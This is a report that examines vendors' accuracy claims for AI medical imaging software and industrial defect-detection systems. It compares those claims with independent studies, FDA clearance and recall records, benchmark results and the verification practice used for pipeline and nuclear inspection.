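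Rayvolve's worse results in Germany seem more likely to reflect the choice of cases than the change of country. AZmed's test covered 13 parts of the body and left out the ribs and spine, while the Munich team covered 22 regions. AZmed had trained Rayvolve on images from nine countries, including Germany but not the United States, yet the product did better at the four American sites in AZmed's test than it did in Germany.

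The makers' own reader studies, in which doctors examine images with and without the software, suggest that the choice of cases can matter a great deal. Doctors working without the software found 86.6% of the fractures in AZmed's study and, according to Innolitics, 64.8% in Gleamer's. Either AZmed's doctors were much better or its cases were much easier. The companies tested the software alone on other images, but if they selected those in the same way, the difference between 98.8% and 84.1% may reflect the images more than the products.

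The age of the fractures explains part of the gap between the makers' figures and those from Munich. More than half of the Munich patients with fractures had no acute fracture, and finding an old or healing one may be less useful in an emergency department. For acute fractures alone, the three products' averages were between 84.8% and 87.8%. BoneView's average could therefore have been close to Gleamer's own result. Even at 87.8%, Rayvolve's would have been almost six points below the 93.7% in AZmed's file.

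AZmed's newer figures are only slightly closer to the Munich result. In May 2026, seven months after the Munich study appeared, the FDA cleared a new version of Rayvolve. Innolitics' *Rayvolve* (2026) gives the new version's sensitivity as 96.9% and its specificity as 87.3% on 6,246 radiographs. These are again the maker's test results. The new version may be better than the one the Munich team used, but a hospital in Munich would need to run it on its own patients to know.

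### RBfracture and the disagreement between outside tests

RBfracture had the lowest sensitivity in Munich, but the study of three European hospitals found a sensitivity of at least 80% at every site. That study included 500 consecutive patients per hospital with suspected fractures of the arms, legs, hands, feet, shoulders or hips. The Munich test covered more of the body and included many old fractures. When the Munich team counted only acute fractures, RBfracture's average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 77.2% to at least 84.8%, close to the range at the three European hospitals.

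In the three-hospital study, sensitivity for wrists and hands was 75% at one site and between 91% and 94% at the others. A buyer who saw only the overall range of 80% to 86% would not expect such a difference.

Another outside comparison, *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025), found no significant difference between BoneView and RBfracture in sensitivity or specificity. The two products' results agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. In Munich, however, BoneView's sensitivity was about 15 points higher than RBfracture's. Neither finding came from a vendor's advertisement, so biased marketing cannot explain why they differ.

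Scoring may be one cause. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* counted every suspicious or doubtful finding as an alert. If the Munich team did not, a product that often returns "suspicion" would lose more sensitivity there than one that usually gives a definite result. The difficulty of the cases matters too. Subtle abnormalities made up 66% and 70% of those the two products missed, but only about a fifth of those they found. A test set with twice as many subtle fractures would noticeably lower both products' sensitivity.

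### Products that matched or beat radiologists

Several chest products did better in a Dutch study than the Sheffield test might suggest. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) tested how well seven products found lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays of 386 patients from Dutch hospitals. A chest radiologist used CT scans to establish the right answers. Seventeen doctors with varying experience read 140 of the same X-rays.

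The doctors had an average AUC of 0.81. HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays* gives the AUCs of the four products that did significantly better: 0.93 for Lunit, 0.90 for Annalise, 0.88 for Oxipit and 0.86 for Milvue. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* also lists the products from InferVision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno, which showed no clear difference from the doctors.

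Lunit's AUC of 0.93 agrees well with its earlier claim. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a study by Lunit and Massachusetts General Hospital, reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 85% for nodules. If the scores of patients with and without nodules follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 85% at the same specificity.

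The conditions did not match closely. Lunit's study used 5,485 participants in an American screening trial, so the result seems to have held in a different country with different patients, which makes the agreement more impressive. But it is also weaker evidence, because the software versions may have differed and the Dutch set might by chance have been easier. The paper by Yoo and colleagues also reported that when the algorithm was used to detect cancer instead of nodules, its sensitivity was 94%, but only 3% of its alerts were correct.

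The same Dutch project tested two products that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which doctors use to assess growth. Because the result is an age rather than a yes or no, the researchers measured how far each estimate was from that of a panel of three to five experts. On 326 patients, the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.57 years for one product and 0.63 for the other. It was 0.68 years for 14 human readers, and the researchers found no significant difference.

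Bone age assessment may suit software unusually well because the hand is in a standard position, every image has an answer, and the software does not have to search for a rare abnormality. Although the good result is reliable evidence about these two products, it is therefore a poor guide to how a cancer detector will perform.

Human readers can also be at a disadvantage in such tests. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection* reports that the Dutch researchers acknowledged their readers had no clinical information about the patients and worked on a research platform. In a 2023 Danish test, radiologists outperformed four commercial chest products. Louis Plesner, who led that study, said the software's weakness might be its inability to use a patient's history and earlier scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI*.

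More recent software still does not always outperform radiologists. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, published in June 2026, compared two products with two radiologists on CT scans of 102 patients, who had 353 nodules or larger masses. The radiologists found 90% to 94% of them and the products found 80% to 89%. The products also marked five to eight false spots per scan, compared with two to four for the radiologists. The products had more trouble with patients who had many nodules and with large, oddly shaped masses, while the radiologists tended to miss faint, hazy nodules. Because their weaknesses differ, a radiologist and a product could find more together than either would alone, if the radiologist has time to reject the extra false alarms.

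### What counts as a miss on an X-ray

A CT scan shows many abnormalities that an X-ray cannot, so a tester who relies on CT has to decide whether to count those that are invisible on the X-ray. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, published in September 2026, shows how much this decision can change a sensitivity figure. The study used 1,707 chest X-rays, each paired with a CT scan from about the same time. The CT scans showed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them, or 55%, on the X-rays.

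The researchers calculated sensitivity from only the abnormalities visible on X-ray. A product that found 80% of these and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% by this method, but only 44% if every abnormality on CT counted. Both figures would be correct, but the first is more useful for judging the software, and the second for deciding whether a patient with a clear X-ray still needs a CT scan.

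The Sheffield team made a similar choice. About 84 of its patients had confirmed cancer, but it calculated the main results from only the 72 whose tumours were visible. If the best product had missed the other 12, its overall sensitivity for lung cancer would have been about 67% instead of 78%. A vendor could truthfully quote the higher number, but a family doctor might easily read it as the chance that the test would catch a patient's cancer.

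### Which products outsiders get to test

Independent comparisons usually cover only some of the products on sale. The Dutch researchers tested nine of 17 eligible products. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* compared three products approved for detecting fractures in children, made by Gleamer, Radiobotics and Milvue. AZmed, which makes a fourth, declined to take part.

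A company may decline to take part in a study for many reasons, including the cost of supporting it or doubts about its design. AZmed's product did appear in the Munich test. But if vendors that expect poor results decline more often, published comparisons will make the market look better than it is. Buyers can see which developers have no recent entry in NIST's voluntary tests, but in medicine they might not learn that a vendor had refused unless the researchers reported it.

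Anonymous results may persuade more vendors to take part, but buyers can't see which products were tested. The September 2026 chest X-ray study calls its two products A and B. A was better at finding fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and B raised fewer false alarms for the same conditions. A hospital could use that finding to decide which kind of product it wanted, but not which one to buy.

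In an editorial on the Sheffield test, Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp of Radboud University Medical Centre called on scientists and professional societies to develop a common framework for comparing products. They considered it "equally important" to find out why products differ. Researchers could study these differences most easily if they knew each product's threshold and training images, but anonymous results make it hard for other teams to contribute.

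### Results when doctors use the software

Most of these products assist doctors, who make the diagnosis themselves. The software's accuracy alone does not determine what happens to a patient, since a doctor can ignore a correct alert or accept a wrong one. The makers' reader studies measure doctors' accuracy with and without the software. With Rayvolve, 24 doctors increased their sensitivity from 86.6% to 95.5% on 186 cases, and their specificity hardly changed. With BoneView, doctors' sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% and their specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%. In the three-hospital study of RBfracture, clinicians' sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points.

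All three products improved doctors' results by roughly ten points, although the software's performance on its own varied widely between tests. Buyers may therefore learn more from the improvement than from the product's own sensitivity. But doctors in reader studies know they are being tested and see far more fractures than usual, so they may pay more attention to the software than they would during a night shift.

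The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. Antonissen and colleagues named the Swedish MASAI trial as an example of the high-level evidence that appeared after their survey ended. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers and colleagues (2026) reports the trial's full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without AI, the normal practice in Sweden.

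Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. The share of cancers missed at screening fell by about a quarter. Because the women were randomly assigned to the two groups, differences in age or health are unlikely to explain this difference. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Sensitivity in a screening trial can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer cancers are diagnosed between screenings. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups were the same size, the published percentages imply that radiologists with AI found about 29% more cancers at screening, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from extra detections. Some of the women with these additional cancers will have benefited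 from earlier treatment, while others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Longer follow-up could show how many women fall into each category.

The trial measured radiologists and software working together, so it did not test a vendor's accuracy claim. It is still better evidence for a screening programme than a figure for the software alone, because the programme needs to know how the two perform together. Such trials remain rare outside breast imaging, as Antonissen and colleagues noted.

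A British trial of chest X-ray software, which ReachMD summarised in 2026, was less encouraging. The software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue but did not replace a reader. The average time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The software's findings differed from the radiologists' reports on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 6,750, about one in four.

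Patients did not receive a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment any sooner. A saving of 13 hours may matter little if a patient then waits days or weeks for a scan. The trial compared X-rays with and without priority, so it could not show whether having the software was better than not having it. It did show that the software could find cancers and speed up reports without shortening the wait for treatment.

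## Recalls and other evidence after medical devices reach the market

Comparative tests and large trials cover few AI medical devices, so recalls and problem reports are the main public evidence of how most of them perform after sale. A recall is a company's correction or removal of a product already on the market. Healthcare Brew notes that it can range from a quick software update to complete withdrawal.

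### The 510(k) route

AI medical devices usually reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. The maker chooses a predicate, which is an earlier device legally on sale, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective, despite any technical differences. The FDA reviews the submission, including the maker's own test results, and clears the device if it agrees.

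A maker can meet the standard by comparing a new device with an existing one, called the predicate, without showing that either improves patients' health. Once cleared, the new device can serve as the predicate for the next, so a long series of products can reach the market without a prospective trial of any of them. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance on choosing predicates and on when a maker needs clinical data to show equivalence. MedTech Dive reported in August 2025 that the agency had not finalised the guidance.

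The review can still be demanding. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, describes an April 2026 letter in which the agency looked back at several years of submissions for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had already brought similar software to market, so even experienced companies had submitted evidence that FDA reviewers found inadequate. Buyers who see only the final public summary would not know this.

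### Two studies of recalls

Lee and colleagues matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall, with 182 recall events in total. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a recall covering five listed devices would count as five events.

About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were new, and a device cleared in 2023 had not been on the market long enough to be recalled in its third year. Using a method that accounts for devices' different times on the market, the researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years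 after that. The risk was still highest in the first year, though by less than the 43% might suggest.

Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to group devices by the clinical validation their makers had reported, which was either none, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. After adjusting for ownership, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among devices with at least one recall, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. The last two averages provide no evidence that prospective trials prevented repeat recalls better than tests on existing data did, although the researchers suggest requiring prospective evaluation.

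The difference by ownership was larger. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. They had about ten times as many recall events per device on the market as private companies. The adjusted odds of any recall were 5.9 times as high, with a wide interval of 2.4 to 14.6. (Healthcare Brew presented 92% and 53% as figures for public and private companies respectively, but both describe public companies.)

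Most recalled devices made by public companies had no reported clinical validation. The share was 96.9% for smaller public companies and 77.7% for established ones, but only 40% for private companies. These percentages do not show how likely an unvalidated device is to be recalled, because they leave out the unvalidated devices in each group that were not recalled.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides these missing counts for a similar set of 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them by the end of August 2024. The last column of the table shows the researchers' estimates for radiology devices that combine software and hardware and had no safety problems in the databases they searched.

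| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices recalled | Estimated one-year recall risk (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of devices with one, close to the odds ratio of 2.8 in the earlier study. Most of the difference disappeared once the model adjusted for other characteristics. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of recall at any given time, was 1.39 for devices with missing information, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly lower risk, no effect or a much higher risk.

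Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe missing information as one of the most significant factors. They counted an association as evidence of increased risk if their model gave it at least an 80% probability of being real, which is lower than the usual 95% threshold. The model had more than 30 candidate variables but only 43 recalled devices, and it was designed to shrink weak effects towards zero. A modest true effect could therefore look smaller than it is.

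### Why the counts differ

Most of the gap between 182 and 43 arises because Lee and colleagues counted recall events, while Ren and colleagues counted recalled devices. Counted by device, the figures are 60 and 43. Lee and colleagues' data ran about three months later and included 47 more devices, but these are unlikely to account for all 17 extra recalled devices. The teams probably also matched recalls to products differently.

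Ren and colleagues took their list of devices and recalls from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). The median time from authorisation to recall in that list was about 15 months, which is consistent with the finding that 43% of recall events came within a year.

The two studies agree partly because they use the same FDA records for nearly the same period, so the second is more a reanalysis than a confirmation. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a 2026 project to predict recalls, offers even less independent support because its developers used Lee and colleagues' dataset. They found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most useful predictor, and they presented this as agreement with Lee and colleagues.

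The US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers in the 2025 study. The department did not deny them in that statement, and the article reports no other count from it. Independent teams can get noticeably different totals from public records, as the gap between 60 and 43 shows. Only an official list linking every recall to an AI device would settle the number.

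### Recalls as a measure of accuracy

The argument that poor validation leads to inaccurate products assumes that recalls are a reasonable sign of inaccuracy. Some evidence supports this, since makers attributed 109 of the 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors, covering about 935,000 units. Clinical validation might catch such errors. But the category could also include a programming fault that displays a correct result in the wrong place, which testing the algorithm on more patients might not reveal.

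Other recalls had little to do with accuracy. Delays or loss of function caused 44 of them, physical hazards 14 and biochemical hazards 13. Image analysis software alone cannot create a biochemical hazard, so the sample must include physical products as well as software.

In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 29 of 239 products that combined software with a device (12.1%), but only 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%). The adjusted hazard of recall was 4.45 times as high for the combined products, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66, which makes this a much firmer result than the one for missing studies. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so if makers of scanners with built-in AI also tend to report fewer clinical studies, some of the apparent benefit of validation could be a difference between scanners and standalone software.

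A fairer test would include only standalone programs recalled for wrong results. The 2026 study had just 14 standalone programs recalled for any reason, too few to divide further with confidence.

**Wider use brings more reports.** A fault that affects one in every 10,000 patients has about a 10% chance of appearing if a product is used on 1,000 patients, and is almost certain to appear if it is used on 100,000. Neither study adjusted for the number of patients. Large public companies may have more recalls partly because more hospitals use their products, and they may also have more staff to investigate complaints. Investor pressure, the explanation Lee and colleagues suggest, could still contribute, but their figures can't separate it from these causes.

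"No reported validation" is also an uncertain label, because the researchers could see only what the FDA's summaries disclosed. A maker that tested its product properly but disclosed little would look the same in these datasets as one that did no clinical testing. The summaries often omit details. Allegretto's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* describes a review of 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. About 64% of the summaries reported using clinical data for validation, but only 4% gave patient demographics and about half specified how the testers had established the right answers. Even among the 13 recalled devices for which Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study, only four had details of the study's design.

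Inaccurate products may also never be recalled. Ren and colleagues found reports of unexpected or incorrect output for 26 devices, and makers had recalled only ten of them. Some of the other 16 may have needed no correction, or makers may have fixed them with updates that did not count as recalls. Lee and colleagues say their study missed such updates.

A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to notice than a crash. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 people screened have a disease, software with a specificity of 93% and a sensitivity of 90% would raise about 78 alerts per 1,000 people, nine of them correct. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would raise about 77. A hospital watching the number of alerts would see almost no change, although the software would miss twice as many patients with the disease. To detect the drop, the hospital would have to find out later which patients without an alert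 had the disease.

The FDA made a similar point in its April 2026 letter, saying that a patient's true condition may not be known until after such software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The agency was responding to a petition that argued radiologists could readily detect important changes in the software by looking at the images. In breast screening, Carey reports, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an alert was right.

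### Early mammography software

Computer-aided detection for mammograms is a well-known example of software that became routine without making doctors more accurate. It marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. The FDA first allowed such a product onto the market in 1998, through premarket approval, a stricter process than 510(k). American screening centres then adopted the technology widely.

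Researchers later compared mammogram readings with and without the software, using screening registries that link mammograms to cancers diagnosed afterward. Neither of two large studies, published in 2007 and 2015, found that the software improved radiologists' overall accuracy.

This kind of failure would not normally lead to a recall. The software could mark spots exactly as designed without helping radiologists, and no single patient's result would reveal the problem. Detecting it took records of many thousands of women, including those whose cancers appeared after a clear mammogram. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between clinics or patients could have affected it, but researchers could at least use a registry to count missed cancers, which they cannot do with recall databases.

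The case also suggests that a stricter route to market would not be enough by itself. A premarket test can show that software marks tumours on a chosen set of images, but the benefit in a clinic also depends on how radiologists respond to the marks. Current products use different methods, and at least one clearly increased sensitivity in the Swedish trial, so the old results do not predict how new software will perform. They do show that a product can be widely used for a long time without an adequate check of its benefits.

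### What the FDA asks of makers after release

Manufacturers must report certain adverse events, including some malfunctions, to the FDA's MAUDE database, and health professionals can report voluntarily. Makers of 552 of the 903 devices in the 2026 study could send grouped summaries of some malfunctions instead of individual reports. Ren and colleagues matched MAUDE reports to only 52 of the devices. There may be few reports because the devices had few problems, or because nobody recognised the inaccurate results.

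In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from new 510(k) reviews if the maker already had a clearance for the same type. In return, makers would monitor their products after release and meet transparency and training requirements. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argued that regulation was keeping useful tools from American hospitals. It said AI assisted with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States and cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

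Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to existing ones. It also objected that prospective trials of such software were still relatively scarce.

The FDA denied the exemption petition on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited the limits of monitoring after release and would not accept manufacturer-led plans as a substitute for its own review. Carey adds that the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan. The agency pointed makers instead to predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes in advance how it will modify its software and test the changes. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes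 without a new submission each time.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. It recommends what makers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life, including maintenance after release. For fiscal 2026, the FDA placed the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. Even when final, the recommendations would not bind makers the way a regulation does.

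The FDA is also still gathering ideas on how to measure performance in hospitals. In September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to detect "performance drift", including changes in a device's input and output (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which it asked about monitoring after release, among other subjects (FDA, 2026). Neither document requires a maker to measure its product's sensitivity in hospitals or to publish the result.

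A more practical step is a contract with the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, which the nonprofit announced on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) had reported that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices over time in real use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals.

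ECRI had already expanded its own problem reporting network in August to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care, and Schabacker said reports had begun to arrive. Such reports can reveal incidents that hospitals notice, but measuring how often a product misses disease would also require hospitals to follow up patients for whom it raised no alert.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection hospitals get from having a clinician check the software's reading of an X-ray. A brief look doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors, so he wants hospitals to specify what the clinician must check and to audit whether the check works. He also advised hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use.

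## Defect detection in industry

Most factory inspection systems go on sale without a review like the FDA's, so buyers have no public files of test results. According to Cognex, which makes such systems, high-resolution cameras photograph products on the line and software checks the images for faults. Some software learns to recognise particular defects from labelled examples. Anomaly detection software learns only from pictures of good parts and flags anything that looks different, which suits factories that have few defective parts or cannot predict every fault.

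Inspecting pipelines and structures requires sensors other than cameras. In-line inspection tools travel inside a pipeline and measure corrosion and cracks in its wall. In nuclear plants, examiners send ultrasound into metal and look for echoes from hidden cracks. Both industries have formal ways of checking these inspections, which factory camera systems generally lack.

### What vendors advertise

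Vendors often claim detection rates of 99% or more. iFactory's *AI Inspection Automation with Defect Detection Using Computer Vision* gives a rate of 99.7% for AI and 78% for human inspectors, and calls its figures "field-validated results from live deployments". Overview.ai's *100% Accuracy AI Vision* (2025) argues that manufacturers need "perfect accuracy" and that the latest technology delivers it. Vision Systems Design's *Federal Package Achieves >99% Defect Detection Rate* credits Cognex systems with "greater than 99% defect detection accuracy" on a customer's deodorant packaging lines.

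"Accuracy" can be ambiguous in these claims. For burrs and sharp edges, iFactory's *AI Defect Detection* lists 98% to 99.3% accuracy and a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. If accuracy has its usual meaning, the system misclassified at least 0.7% of parts. False alarms make up at most 0.5% of parts, so missed defects must make up at least 0.2%, which is impossible on a line where only 0.1% of parts are defective. Either iFactory's figures come from a test set with a much higher defect rate, or "accuracy" means something else here, such as sensitivity.

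### Why independent tests are few

There are few public independent tests of commercial inspection products. Manufacturers treat images of their products and faults as trade secrets, so researchers often rely on public datasets, as *SafeRestore* (2026) did for restoring inspection images. No public body runs a common test like NIST's. Academic contests come closest, but they test research methods. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, 2026) describes one contest in which 21 teams submitted final results and 12 provided models and technical reports.

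Defects are also rare, which makes a 99% figure less useful than it sounds. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective and a system has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 parts, it rejects 99 of the 100 defective ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 9% of the rejected parts are defective, so the factory must inspect all 1,098 again or throw away about ten good parts for every bad one.

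The rarity of defects also makes sensitivity hard to verify. If a system's true sensitivity is 99%, the chance that it finds all of *n* defective parts is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If a system finds all of about 300 defective parts, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 99%. If it misses one, the tester needs about 473 defective parts to reach the same conclusion.

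If one part in 1,000 is defective, the tester needs about 300,000 parts from the line to collect 300 defective ones. Someone also has to examine all of them by another method, because the system may have passed some of the defective parts. To show a sensitivity of at least 99.7%, the figure iFactory advertises, the tester would need about 1,000 defective parts, which would take about a million parts from the line.

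A good system can fail such a test by chance. One with a true sensitivity of 99.7% would still miss at least one of 299 defective parts about 59% of the time. Factories can save time by testing with stored or artificial defective parts, but the result then depends on how closely those parts resemble future defective ones.

### The MVTec benchmarks

Few outsiders can test the products themselves, so the nearest independent evidence comes from public image collections. The German machine vision company MVTec Software published a widely used one, MVTec AD, in 2019. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point on MVTec AD and similar collections.

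Heckler-Kram and colleagues' new benchmark has more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test data secret and scores those images only on its own server. The leading methods that the researchers tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how well software locates defects without marking too much of the good surface.

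Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, ran one leading method on both benchmarks. Its AUC for separating defective from good images, where 50% is chance, fell from 99.7% to 63.4%, and its AU-PRO fell from 95% to 55%. They had retrained the method on good images from the new benchmark, so the products were not new to it. Lighting explains little of the drop, because the AUC was only 68% even under regular lighting. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from harder products and subtler defects. They trained the default version only once on the new benchmark, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 36 points.

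Scores on the hidden images have since improved. The table shows per-pixel F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the first two rows, and *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last.

| Method | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
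| Best earlier result in each column | 21.8% | 16.7% |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The gain in 2026 was smaller, but stricter rules required each entry to use the same design and settings for every product. Successful entries in 2025 had often varied them between products.

The averages cover products with very different scores. SuperADD scored 88% for fabric and 12% for cans on the hidden images with familiar lighting. It scored 79% for plastic wall plugs on the public test images but only 26% on the hidden ones, a drop that Roming and colleagues attribute mainly to subtler defects.

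These benchmarks show that a near-perfect score can depend on an easy test. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) also describes two leading methods that work very well on MVTec AD and fail on images from other industrial datasets. These results do not disprove the vendors' claims. A factory can reject a part even if the software marks only some of the defect, so a low pixel score does not always mean the software missed a defective part. Engineers can also control the lighting and tune a system for one product.

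MVTec's licence forbids commercial use of the new images, which may discourage vendors from advertising scores on them.

### Tests on real parts

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and partner institutions tested 19 anomaly detection methods on shiny metal parts with very small defects. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), Szklarzewski, George and colleagues report that no method was reliable under all conditions. One method scored 0.86 on one group of images and 0.17 on another with different colouring, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each test group had only 10 to 21 defective parts, so chance may explain some of the variation.

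The researchers also suspected that some of the "good" training images showed defects. They marked an image for expert review if at least six methods flagged it. They later introduced a tool that highlights possible defects but leaves the final decision to an inspector.

Other recent results come from the teams that built the systems. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports a system that found all 104 defective components but at first rejected 576 of every 1,000 good ones. Adding the manufacturer's acceptance rules cut this to 109. Finding 104 out of 104 shows with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least 97%. If one part in 1,000 were defective, even the improved system would reject about 109 good parts for every defective one.

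The reference standard can be wrong too. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) describes a system that missed 6 of 96 defective parts. Its developers found that most of its apparent false alarms were real defects that human inspectors had overlooked. However, correcting only those labels would favour the software, because defective parts that both the inspectors and the software missed would still count as good.

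A pharmaceutical line used a stricter comparison, in which the machine had to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same test kit. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) explains that the machine examined each product ten times and had to classify it correctly at least seven times. A defective vial that the machine rejected in seven runs therefore counted as a success, although at that rate a single inspection would miss it three times in ten.

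A pilot on an active kitchen-appliance assembly line at the Silverline factory comes closest to a field trial. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy, with most errors being false alarms on a white cooker hood. Time per check fell from 82 seconds to 61. Operators also looked at the component 82% less often during inspection, which the project team presents as a lighter workload, but it could also mean that operators are less likely to notice a defect the system misses.

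### Pipeline tools and excavation

Pipeline operators can check a supplier's accuracy figures by uncovering some of the reported defects and measuring them directly. If a supplier states that 80% of its inspection tool's depth readings are within ±10% of the true depth, the operator calculates the share of readings for the uncovered defects that meet that tolerance. Irth, a pipeline software company, says operators can also compare the tool's readings with defects they have already excavated, measured and recoated.

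The American Petroleum Institute's standard API 1163, *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2021), covers how companies qualify inspection systems and verify and validate their results. The standard is voluntary unless an authority makes it mandatory.

Inspectioneering's *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163 In-Line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2022) recounts an accident that preceded the standard. In 1997 a supplier's analyst mistook a buckle in a pipeline for a T-shaped fitting. The buckle failed, and the pipeline leaked on 7 April 2000. US investigators concluded that the mistake had kept the operator from knowing that the pipe needed closer inspection. API published the first edition of the standard five years after the leak.

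A few excavations provide only weak evidence of a tool's accuracy. A tool with just 60% of its readings within tolerance would still have about a one in six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Field measurements also have errors. In an example from the inspection supplier ROSEN, more than 20% of readings fell outside the stated tolerance when engineers ignored those errors. ROSEN's *Improving Confidence In ILI Data Through In-Field Verification* shows that every reading passes if the check allows for field errors of 3 mm either way, but such a loose check is a poor test of the tool.

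Digging up a pipeline only where the inspection tool reported defects cannot show how many it missed elsewhere. Recoated defects help because the operator already knows where they are and can check whether the tool reported them. The Pipeline Operators Forum's *Field verification procedures for ILI* (2021) says that many operators want only to confirm one reported defect and do not assess the inspection process as a whole.

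### Blind trials in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants used to follow ultrasonic inspection rules that specified probe angles, calibration and reporting in detail. Employers certified their own examiners, and nobody had measured how reliably the prescribed methods found cracks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this history in *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*.

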